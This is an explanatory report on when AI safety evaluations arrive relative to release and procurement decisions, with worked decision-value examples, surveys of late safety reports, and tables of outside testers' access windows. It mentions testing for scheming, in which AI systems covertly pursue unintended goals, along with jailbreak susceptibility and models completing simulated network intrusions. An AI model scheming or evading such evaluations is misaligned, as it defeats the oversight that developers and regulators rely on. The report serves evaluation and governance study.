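# AI safety evaluations that arrive after the decision to release, buy or fund

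## What makes a test result too late

An AI safety evaluation is a test or study of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Testers might check whether a language model can help someone make a biological weapon, whether it deceives its users, or whether a clever prompt gets past its refusals. Companies cite such results when they release a model. Government buyers, regulators and investors have reason to want them too.

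A test result can change a decision only if it arrives while the decision is still open. Outsiders find it hard to tell whether results arrive that early, because they usually see when a report came out but not when anyone in charge first read the findings.

### Who tests, and what they test

Most testing happens inside the companies that build the models. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations for its September 2026 release in-house, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, defines system cards (which some companies call model cards) as technical reports on how companies develop, evaluate and deploy their systems. Anthropic says that input from outside testers contributes to its launch decisions, but the company makes the decision itself.

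Two private organisations often appear as outside testers. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses a lot of free model access from them. Apollo Research tests for "scheming", in which AI systems covertly pursue goals their makers did not intend. It tested OpenAI's o1 model before the public release in 2024 and has since become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose. In 2026 it announced a pilot in which six of its staff work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*.

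Governments also test AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has been building its testing team since November 2023. It tests leading systems before and after release, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, and had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on models not yet available to the public. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers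 can see capabilities the safeguards would hide.

A test result can arrive in time for a decision but describe a different version of the model from the one released. Testers receive a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at some point in its training. Anthropic calls these "snapshots" and says that its system card covers the final ones unless it notes otherwise. Outside testers may get an earlier one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model may change so much in that time that the tested version is no longer a good guide to the released one.

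In September 2026 Apollo Research argued that testing only the last checkpoint could not have caught a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, because the incident arose much earlier in development. If that is right, some tests come too late even when they are finished by the release date.

### Which decisions a late result can still change

A commitment is a decision to release, buy, approve or fund that is costly or impossible to undo. How costly varies enormously.

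Releasing a model online is among the easier decisions to reverse if the company keeps the model on computers it controls. The company can watch how people use the model and switch it off in an afternoon, though it cannot take back the answers the model has already given. A purchase contract with a termination clause is somewhat harder to reverse. The buyer can leave, but typically after a notice period, perhaps with a fee, and with staff who have arranged their work around the product. Regulatory approval is harder still to reverse, because a regulator generally needs new evidence and a formal procedure to withdraw it, and the product can stay in use during the procedure.

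Once a data center is built, the money spent on it can't be recovered. The OECD, which advises governments on economic policy, counts equipment with only one specific use among irreversible investments and gives fishing fleets as the usual example. A data center is less irreversible than a fishing fleet because its owner can run a different model on it.

Releasing a model's weights for download is the hardest kind of release to reverse. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and once a company has posted them, anyone can keep a copy. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical comparison of release policies, Commey (2026) gives open weights an extra one-time cost because nobody can recall the copies. Commey also assumes that a sophisticated user can remove any safeguards released with the weights.

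The order is rough, and a contract with very high exit fees may be harder to undo than an approval. A termination clause also fails to keep a decision open if no official would dare to use it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, repeats a caution from the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal that a decision made in stages is a real option only if the right to choose later is credible, the possible loss is limited, and a meaningful choice remains.

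### Four dates and four outcomes

To say whether a result came too late, one needs four dates:

- the day the decision-maker made the commitment;
- the day the result reached the decision-maker, which may be some time after the testers had it;
- the day the result became public;
- the last day on which the decision-maker could still reverse the commitment cheaply.

The results of one set of tests can come out on several dates. For example, OpenAI described its work on an upcoming model's cybersecurity risks in *Path to Astra* before releasing the model, and left further details for the system card at launch.

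A test result is late if it did not exist, or had not reached the decision-maker, at the time of the commitment. Suppose a hospital signs a contract for a triage tool on 1 March, and a trial in June shows that the tool misses one stroke in ten. The harm from the delay depends on how long the hospital can leave the contract without a fee. If it can do so until September, the June result is still useful. If free exit ended in April, the hospital must either pay to leave or keep using a tool that misses strokes.

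A developer may have a test result before it decides to release a model but publish it only after the release. For example, its chief executive might read the test report on 12 April, the model might go online on 20 April, and the public might get the report in mid-May. Until then, customers would not have the result. Anyone who knows only the release and publication dates cannot tell this case from one in which the result reached the developer after its decision.

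A finding is overridden, rather than late, when decision-makers receive it before they commit and go ahead anyway. For example, testers at a government agency might tell the purchasing officer on Monday that an AI assistant leaks personal records, and the officer might still sign the contract on Friday. Faster testing would not have prevented the purchase, because the officer had the result before signing.

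Finally, an evaluation is missing if someone promised, required or expected it but no public record of it exists. For example, a company might pledge to test whether each new model can help people make biological weapons, and then release a model. If nobody outside the company has seen a result two years later, the company may have skipped the test, or run it without publishing the result.

These distinctions matter because each problem needs a different remedy. A late finding calls for earlier tests or a later commitment, and late publication calls for a disclosure rule. An overridden finding calls for something that binds the decision-maker, such as a gate, which is a rule that a commitment may not go ahead until a stated test is finished or passed. A gate that required only a finished test would not have stopped the purchasing officer.

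### What the timing is worth

The value of a test result depends on when it arrives. Suppose a company has a finished model with a 5% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it is worth 10 if it is safe and −100 if it is dangerous, and not releasing it is worth 0.

Suppose releasing a model gains a company 10 if the model is safe and loses it 100 if the model is dangerous, and there is a 5% chance that it is dangerous. Releasing the model untested is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 on average. If the company gets a perfect, free test result before it decides, it can release the model if safe and shelve it if dangerous, which is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 on average. The result adds 5, all of it from the one case in twenty where the company shelves the model.

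Suppose the same result arrives after release. If the model runs online, the company can withdraw it. If withdrawal avoids 40% of the harm, the average is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 60 = 6.5, so the late result adds 2, where an early one would have added 5. If the company has posted the weights for download, it can't withdraw them, so the average stays at 4.5 and the late result adds nothing.

Waiting always loses some of the benefit of release, which the calculation so far leaves out. Suppose the delay for testing reduces the benefit of a safe model from 10 to 7. Testing first is then worth 0.95 × 7 = 6.65. This is barely better than releasing at once and testing afterwards for the online model, but still much better for downloadable weights.

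| | Model served online | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Release, never test | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Release, result arrives afterwards | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Test first, waiting is free | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Test first, waiting costs 3 | 6.65 | 6.65 |
| Break-even cost of waiting | about 3.2 | about 5.3 |

The break-even cost in the last row comes from setting the two strategies equal. Write *p* for the chance of danger, *H* for the harm, *r* for the share of the harm that withdrawal avoids, and *c* for the cost of waiting. Testing first is better when

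(1 − *p*) × *c* < *p* × (1 − *r*) × *H*.

The left side is the loss from delay, which the company bears only if the model turns out to be safe. The right side is the harm that a late withdrawal fails to prevent. The two sides are equal when *c* is 0.05 × 60 / 0.95, or about 3.2, for the online model, and about 5.3 for downloadable weights, where *r* is zero. The benefit of 10 appears on neither side, so a model's high value is a reason not to wait only if the delay itself destroys much of that value.

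The break-even cost for the online model depends heavily on the chance of danger. It drops to about 0.6 if that chance is 1% and rises to about 6.7 if it is 10%. People who disagree only about that chance can therefore reasonably disagree about whether a launch should wait.

### Option value

Economists worked out this logic for land development in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in a separate paper that year, studied irreversible decisions under uncertainty. In the simplest version, a planner must decide whether to develop a piece of land now or leave it undeveloped for now. Development is permanent, and nobody yet knows what the land will be worth in its natural state, but the planner will learn this later.

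Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, boils the argument down to a comparison of two planners. One will learn the facts before making the later choice. The other replaces the unknown future with its average and settles everything today. The gap between them is

E[max] − max E,

that is, the average of the best choices in each possible future, minus the best single choice on the averages. It is never negative, and it does not depend on any dislike of risk. In the release example the best choices average 9.5, the best single choice is worth 4.5, and the gap is the 5 that a free early test added. Arrow and Fisher's name for it was quasi-option value.

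Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck reached the same quantity by studying business investment in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. A firm can sink money into a factory today, or wait a year and see whether the price of its product rises or falls. An expected profit is not enough reason to build today, because the firm would give up the chance to decide next year, when it knows the price. Fisher showed that their model and the environmental one are formally equivalent.

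Fisher's point about postponing decisions applies directly to safety tests. The option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns something by waiting, and that information has value only because the decision-maker can still postpone. A company doesn't improve its release decision by delaying the launch for three months without running tests, or by running excellent tests after it has posted the model's weights.

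### What the example leaves out

Testers can miss a dangerous capability (a false negative) or overrate the danger (a false positive). Charnock and colleagues argue that limited access and short testing windows make both errors more likely. If the test misses one dangerous model in five and the waiting penalty is 3, the value of testing first falls from 6.65 to 5.65. The value of releasing an online model and applying the same test afterwards falls only from 6.5 to 6.1, so releasing first becomes the better option. For downloadable weights, testing first is still better, at 5.65 against 4.5.

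Some harms may not show up in a laboratory at all. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models a case where only real use reveals harm. Wider adoption makes a regulator more likely to notice the harm, and the regulator learns nothing by waiting. If adoption is reversible, even a regulator who expects a net loss at first can be right to allow it in full, provided the odds are not too bad, because what the regulator learns is worth the expected loss. If adoption is irreversible, the regulator should be more cautious, though some early use may still be justified. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also let society learn about risks over time, but they find that gradual adoption is best. Gans attributes the difference to their assumption that people learn about the risks as time passes,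 whether or not anyone uses the technology.

What testers can learn in a laboratory depends on the danger. They can find out whether a model gives usable instructions for a weapon, but it is harder to find out what happens when millions of people rely on it for medical advice.

The example also offers only two choices, release or wait, but there are often options in between. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* adds a small trial, which costs a limited amount and lets the firm learn how the system works in its own offices before deciding on the large commitment. A company can do something similar by offering a model online before posting its weights.

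Waiting can also carry risks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models when to pause AI development for safety research, weighing the hazard people face during the pause against the future hazard it removes. In this model, an early pause is best if research is equally productive at every stage and its lessons apply fully to later AI models. A later pause can be better if stronger AI models speed up the research and early lessons would have become outdated.

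Commey points out that withholding a model delays only people who can't get a similar capability elsewhere, such as from a rival's model. In Commey's baseline, which uses illustrative rather than measured rates, sophisticated attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after about 1.43, so restriction delays the defenders longer. Commey adds that this alone does not make release the better policy, since open release also equips casual wrongdoers who would have found no substitute. In the worked example, if half the harm would happen anyway through someone else's model, both break-even costs halve, to about 1.6 and 2.6, so a delay that costs 3 is not worth it even for downloadable weights.

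The example also assumes that the company's gains and losses are the same as society's. Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms left to themselves adopt a risky technology inefficiently when they do not bear all the damage. Suppose the company would pay for only a fifth of the harm, or 20 of the 100. Posting the weights untested is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5 to the company, compared with 6.65 for testing first. For society, posting them untested is still worth 4.5 and testing first 6.65.

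## How often safety reports appear after a model's release

The fullest count of early and late reporting is in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), which covers social impacts such as bias and energy use. The paper examined what developers had published about their own models and counted 1,302 entries at release (87%) and 191 afterwards (13%). Most of the entries at release seem to record that the developer reported nothing, so the 87% probably overstates how much reporting happens at release.

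### A count of social-impact results

Between July and October 2025 the team searched developers' websites for technical papers, system cards, blog posts and press releases. They assembled 186 release-time reports for models going back to 2018, counting everything a company published at a launch as one report. They also collected 248 sources published after release. Outsiders wrote 211 of these. Developers wrote the other 37, of which 17 covered only their own models and 20 compared their models with competitors'. The 191 late entries therefore come from at most 37 documents.

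Annotators scored each report on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 meant a vague mention, 2 meant a concrete result, and 3 meant enough detail to understand the test properly. When two annotators scored the same item, they gave it the same score 85% of the time.

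The release-time figure of 1,302 appears to count every pairing of a report with a topic, including those where the developer reported nothing, since 186 reports times seven topics is exactly 1,302. The team lists 873 of these entries as empty, which leaves 429 where a developer reported something. If all 191 later entries have some content, the late share is 191 out of 620, or about 31%.

The 13% and 31% are shares of entries, not of models, and one later paper that tests several old models for bias produces several entries. Late reporting probably looks rarer than it is, because when a company had updated a model card, the annotators scored the latest version. A result added months after launch could therefore count as present at launch.

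Some results came out long after the model's release. OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5 came out about a year and a half after the model, and environmental figures for Google's Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large followed between six and eighteen months after release. The late reports tended to be more thorough than the launch-day ones, though Reuel and colleagues call this a preliminary observation. They also point out that a model may already have spread by then, so the results can't help anyone choose between models.

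These percentages don't cover tests of whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. The team reviewed evaluation reports involving METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute but excluded them because they dealt with subjects such as biosecurity. Dangerous-capability tests are also likely to have different timing, because some companies have rules that tie a release to their results, whereas a launch is unlikely to wait for a carbon estimate.

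In autumn 2025 the team interviewed ten people to find out why so many entries were blank. Five worked at for-profit companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation. One company employee said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies leave out environmental figures because they don't want to look bad. If that is typical, companies left many of the entries blank on purpose, not because the work was slow. But the team found the interviewees through professional contacts, and ten people chosen this way can't show how typical it is.

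### Whether a report exists at all

Two other surveys bear on dangerous capabilities more directly, but they record only whether a safety report exists, whatever its date.

The AI Agent Index covers 30 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as booking travel or writing software with limited supervision. All come from developers worth more than a billion dollars. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, from February 2026, only four of the 30 had their own system card at the end of 2025: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents and no data from outside testing for 23. Disclosure was worst for agents that browse the web on a user's behalf, with 64% of the safety-related fields empty.

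Leon Staufer, who led the update, argues that many developers report on the underlying language model but say little about the agent built on it, although much of an agent's risk comes from its tools, memory and planning. This makes late reports harder to count. A company might publish a system card for a model on its release day in January, then build a browser agent on that model in June and publish nothing more. Whether the agent's evaluation counts as timely or missing depends on whether one thinks the January tests cover the agent.

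The second survey, *AI Safety Index* (2026), comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It compares nine of the largest developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published dangerous-capability results for their flagship models. The institute found no such results for the flagships of DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. The Chinese company Z.ai had released the same version of its model that it tested, but gave no details of the tests.

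All five companies that published reports covered biological and cyber risks. All but xAI reported on whether the model could speed up AI research, and only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI reported anything on manipulation.

Google DeepMind changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final round of safety tests, though it described the changes. Its evidence on biological risk included early results from a laboratory human uplift trial, but the Google model in that trial was the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Human uplift trials are controlled experiments that test whether people with AI help get further towards causing harm than people without it. No company had run one on its current flagship.

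Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all had outside testers do some testing before release, with access for varying lengths of time. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing, and the institute found no public information about such testing at the remaining four companies.

The institute relies mostly on what companies choose to disclose and acknowledges that it can't verify their claims. It therefore can't reliably distinguish a company that doesn't test from one that tests but doesn't disclose it. It also did not measure the days between launch and report, which requires checking each release individually.

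### Five releases and their dates

The five cases below show how long after a model's release its safety report can appear. They are well known mostly because somebody complained about them, so they can't be used to estimate how often reports come late.

| Release | Launch | First safety report | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
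| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card; some results on 14 May 2025 | 30 |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | None of its own at launch | – |

Deep Research is a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI opened it first to subscribers paying $200 a month and published the system card 23 days later, on the day it extended the tool to the $20 plan. In the card, OpenAI wrote that it had finished safety testing and internal reviews before the first launch. It also rated the tool a medium cybersecurity risk, the first time it had given any model that rating. By OpenAI's account, the company had the rating before launch but published it only after its first customers had gained access.

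Google gave a different explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tulsee Doshi, who led the product side of Gemini, told TechCrunch in April 2025 that the March release was experimental and that Google would publish a model card once the model was generally available. Doshi added that Google had already done safety testing and adversarial red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Google published the card in mid-April, two months before general availability on 17 June. But the public had been able to use the model since March, and labelling it "experimental" did not protect those users.

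Google may well have run its own tests before releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, as Doshi said, but at least one outside tester came later. Google told Time magazine that it had shared the model with the UK's AI Security Institute only after the release, so anything the institute found came too late to inform the decision to release. A single launch can therefore involve both late publication of the company's own results and late findings from an outside tester.

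An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get a separate system card because it was "not a frontier model". A month later, when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, it published some standard safety results on a new web page. OpenAI argued that a model less capable than its existing ones raises fewer new dangers. This is reasonable for weapons-related tests, where a weaker model probably adds little danger, but less convincing for flaws that less capable models can also have, such as vulnerability to jailbreak prompts.

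xAI took the longest of the companies that did publish a card. About a week after Grok 4's launch Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, wrote on X that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations, but the results stayed private until the model card came out in August. The company did better with the next version, Grok 4.1, whose card carries the date of its release, 17 November 2025.

### GPT-5.4 Pro and the question of what counts as a model

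OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 with a system card for the "Thinking" version but none for the more expensive "Pro" version. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Parv Mahajan and a co-author (2026) objected that Pro was probably the best system in the world for several risky kinds of work, including biological research. Pro scored 89.3% on BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate information on the web, compared with 85.9% for Google's best model and 84.0% for Anthropic's.

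The researchers found the problem by accident. While testing another model, they mistakenly ran GPT-5.2 Pro, an earlier version, on a set of biology tasks instead of the cheaper Thinking version. The mistake cost $6,000, and the scores were noticeably higher than they expected. When they looked for OpenAI's safety results to compare with their own, they found that GPT-5.2 Pro, released on 11 December 2025, had no system card either. Their best guess is that no rival surpassed it on such tasks until Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 56 days later.

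After readers responded, the authors corrected their account to say that the Pro versions are probably not separate models. They seem to run the Thinking model several times on the same question and pick the best answer, an arrangement known as scaffolding. OpenAI had similarly referred readers to the o3 system card for o3-pro in June 2025 because both used the same underlying model. One commenter gave the likely reasoning that if the Thinking model is safe even when a malicious user builds scaffolding around it, it should also be safe with OpenAI's scaffolding.

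That argument works only if the original tests used scaffolding about as good as what OpenAI later sold. OpenAI has not always relied on it. For GPT-5, the company also ran its biological tests on the Pro version, because the Thinking version was near its "High" threshold and extra computation could raise the score. Mahajan and the co-author could find no public results for GPT-5.4 Pro. They say they would bet that OpenAI ran no comparably full set of tests on it, but they did not establish this. They also thought it very unlikely that the model posed a catastrophic danger, largely because OpenAI filters requests about weapons.

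They propose a team of one to three people to run a standard set of tests as soon as a company releases a major model without a proper system card. The results would always arrive after the release, but they would still be useful if the company can restrict or withdraw the model.

### A small tally for late 2026

One narrow way to count is to compare the date of each OpenAI launch under its flagship "Astra" name with the date on the system card. For September to early December 2026, this gives a clear tally, but it covers only two launches.

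| Launch | System card | Safety report public on launch day? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, in stages over several days | Dated 3 September 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, with GPT-6.2 Sol, 17 November 2026 | Published 17 November 2026 | Yes |

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November in ChatGPT Work, its coding tool Codex and its service for developers (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers both models, has the same publication date. It includes a change log, which should make it easier to separate what OpenAI reported on launch day from what it added later. More change logs would have helped the annotators in the social-impact study, who scored only the latest version of each document.

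GPT-6 Astra is harder to classify. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September on its title page, but the file may have gone online on a different day. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI offered the model first to "a limited set of organizations" and promised it to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. If the card appeared between those two steps, it came after the model's release to the first organisations but before its release to everyone else.

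One of the two launches had a safety report on launch day. Whether the other did is unconfirmed, and neither report has been shown to be late. The rule excludes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 and Meta's Muse Wonder, so the result can't be applied to them. Two launches by one company are far too few to estimate a rate. At most, they suggest that OpenAI doesn't always leave a gap like the 23 days between Deep Research's release and its safety report.

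Staged launches also complicate any larger tally. Deep Research, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra all reached some users before others, and for the first two, whether the report was late depends on which launch date is used. The best date seems to be the first day that people outside the company and its testers could use the model, because that is when the company begins to expose others to the risk. A tally using that date would show more late reports than one based on general availability.

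### Why a late report does not prove a late test

A safety test reported by launch day must have finished by then, but one reported later may have finished before or after the launch.

The share of late reports is therefore the maximum share of late tests. At most 31% of the social-impact tests finished after release, if the dates behind the figure worked out above are right, and the true share could be zero. Some late results may be hidden in revised model cards, which would raise the maximum. The empty boxes have no such maximum, because without a report nobody outside the company knows whether a test took place.

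A safety report can come out after the model's release for innocent reasons. Staff have to write it, lawyers have to read it, and somebody has to remove details that would help someone make a weapon. But a gap of several weeks is also long enough to run many of the tests after the release.

A safety report can come out on launch day even if its last results arrived that morning. By then the company has usually committed itself by setting a date, telling its partners and preparing its computers, so those results can be too late to change much. Companies seldom state in a system card when the results reached the people who could stop the launch.

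Better evidence would include test logs showing which checkpoint the testers used and when they finished, and a dated memo or minutes of the release meeting showing that decision-makers had the result. Outside testers could also state when they got access and when they delivered their findings. Their account would be more convincing than the company's because they have less reason to misstate the dates.

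By this standard, the five cases from 2025 and 2026 are thinly documented. The evidence that testing came first is a company statement for both Deep Research and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a post by an adviser for Grok 4. These accounts may all be true, but none came with dated records. Gemini's outside testing is better documented in one respect, because Google volunteered an unflattering date.

Safety test results can't have informed a model's release if the tests were run on a version that did not exist at launch or used a benchmark that came out afterwards. A reader can sometimes check this from the safety report alone.

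A company that needs time to edit its report could still prove that it had the results by launch day if it published a cryptographic hash of the unedited report that day. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Nobody can work out the report's contents from the hash, but changing even one word of the report would produce a different hash. The company could later show the unedited report to an auditor, who would recompute the hash and confirm that the report existed on launch day. This would not prove that any executive had read the report or that the tests were any good. Some laws now require, in various forms, that the report itself be public by launch day. Such a rule would also show that the tests were done by then, and it would give customers the results when they start using the model.

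## How long outside testers get before a release

Some outside testers publish the dates when they got access to a model and when they delivered their findings. Readers can use these dates to check whether the findings could have reached the developer before the launch. The dates also show that, since late 2024, many testers have had only about a week.

### The documented windows

Most of the entries below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by the Substack writer miclchen, who compiled them with help from Claude Opus 4.6, spot-checked them, and quoted the system card or tester's report behind them. The GPT-6.2 Astra entries come from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). SecureBio tests AI models for biological risks, and Constantin's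 article covers tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Model and launch | Outside tester | Time with the model before launch | Documented in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Various experts | Not stated; recruiting began in August 2022 | System card |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Various red-teamers | About ten weeks (inferred) | System card |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days | METR report |
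| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | System card |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" | System card; METR report |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, starting four weeks before launch | METR report |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week | System card; a paper by outside researchers |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | System card |
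| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | System card |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | System card |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026 | SecureBio | 19 days to final report | SecureBio |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026 | AISI | 4 days | Constantin |

The two figures for o3 may describe the same period. Fifteen working days is three weeks, so OpenAI may have counted working days while METR counted calendar time.

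The list is not a fair sample of the industry, because miclchen left out the many models whose developers did not disclose how long outside testing lasted. miclchen also warns that access seven days before a launch does not mean seven days of testing.

Testers had much more time in 2023. *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, in The Decoder, cites a Financial Times report that GPT-4 had six months of testing while o3's testers had days. The report roughly matches the GPT-4 system card but is less consistent with METR's three weeks with o3, though other testers may have had less time than METR. The table doesn't show a steady decline after 2023. GPT-5's testers had more time than o1-preview's, and the shortest window was for a model from 2026.

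GPT-4o's red-teamers worked from early March 2024 until late June, about six weeks after the launch. Anything they found in those last six weeks came too late for the May release decision, although OpenAI could still change the model because it ran it on its own computers.

Two companies have reported longer windows than OpenAI's. The Future of Life Institute recorded, in the edition of its safety index that covered GPT-5, that one outside tester had Gemini 2.5 Pro for three to five weeks and that one had an xAI model for more than five. Both figures are hard to use. xAI named no testers, and Google's testers worked on a version called "Preview 05-06", which seems to date from 6 May 2025. The public had been using Gemini 2.5 Pro since March, so the testing came before the release only if the release is dated to general availability in June.

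### GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, day by day

METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025. It spent three weeks on the evaluation and shared preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August.

OpenAI had three full working days between receiving METR's preliminary findings and launching, so the findings were not late. That is enough time to postpone a launch, but probably not enough to retrain a model or investigate an unexpected result. METR had 17 working days up to its preliminary results, or 20 if it kept its access until the eve of the launch, which is unclear.

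Outside testing of Claude Opus 4.6 went much faster. Apollo Research received one checkpoint on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January. Anthropic released the model on Thursday 5 February, so Apollo had at most eight working days with the later checkpoint. Apollo has indicated that it had less testing time than these dates suggest. AISI had three working days, and CAISI, the American government's testing centre, had one week.

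Apollo gave no formal assessment. According to the passage of the system card that miclchen quotes, Apollo expected to need a significant amount of time to develop the experiments it wanted. Readers of the card didn't learn whether the model schemes, but they did learn that there was no assessment and why, which is more than they learn about most missing evaluations. If Apollo had instead run its existing tests and reported finding nothing alarming, the card would have looked more reassuring on hardly any more evidence.

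Four months earlier, Anthropic had already acknowledged in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that outside testers had worked at "fairly short notice".

### What a few days do to a result

According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with one to three weeks can often find only the obvious weaknesses. They can try basic prompts and run public benchmarks, but they usually can't design a new test, adapt an old one to an unfamiliar model or repeat a run that failed.

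Much of the lost time would have gone into elicitation, the work of getting a model to do its best. A model may fail a hacking task because it can't hack, or because the testers gave it a clumsy prompt, the wrong tools or too little computing time. AISI found in 2026 that raising an AI agent's computing limit changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A hurried tester who leaves the limit low will tend to make the model look safer than it is.

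Short windows also limit how many times testers can repeat a test. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in one attempt out of twenty. Ten attempts will all fail with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so a tester who stops at ten will more often than not report that the model can't do the task. The tester needs about 60 attempts to reduce the chance of missing the ability to 5%. Sixty attempts at a quiz question take a few minutes, but a single simulated attack on a company network can last a day or more.

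Results may also depend on which checkpoint the testers get. No model had finished "The Last Ones", a simulated break-in at a small company, until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview managed it in 3 of 10 attempts, the AI Security Institute reported. A later checkpoint of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The obvious interpretation is that the model became twice as good at this task between checkpoints, so a test of the early version badly understated the later one's ability.

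The later checkpoint may be more capable, but ten attempts can't establish that. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, a gap at least this wide would appear about 37% of the time. The later checkpoint also completed an industrial control simulation that no model had passed before, which makes a real improvement more likely. Too few repeats and a changing checkpoint compound each other, because testers can't tell whether a new score is due to chance or to a change in the model.

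A former OpenAI technical employee told the Financial Times that testing checkpoints was bad practice. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. That may well be true of a checkpoint from the last week of training, but it is less likely to be true of one from two months earlier.

### The case for 20 working days

The EU code's figure is at least 20 business days for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, similarly says that testers of substantially novel systems often need at least that long.

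Charnock and colleagues treat 20 business days as the minimum under the code. They define three levels of access for outside testers, from only querying the model to fully inspecting its internal workings, and even the lowest level includes 20 days. But the code's phrase "appropriate for most" leaves room for exceptions. The code also exempts a developer from outside evaluation if the model is demonstrably as safe as an existing one, or if the developer can't find a qualified tester despite reasonable efforts.

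Charnock and colleagues surveyed public documents and found no company that appeared to have given outside testers more than 20 business days. Among the later models in the table, only GPT-5 may have reached 20.

With a longer window, the developer has to assign staff to supervise the testers and may have to delay the release, and the model may change in the meantime. Charnock and colleagues see a trade-off between these drawbacks and how much assurance the testers can give, but they don't say how to balance the two. Numbers like those in the worked example at the start can show what the right balance depends on.

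Take a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous, which the company plans to release as downloadable weights. A safe release is worth 10 and a dangerous one −100. Suppose a one-week test catches half of all dangerous models and the delay cuts the benefit of a safe one from 10 to 9. A four-week test catches nine in ten and cuts the benefit to 7. The two options are worth

- 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 6.05 for the short test;
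- 0.95 × 7 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 100 = 6.15 for the long one.

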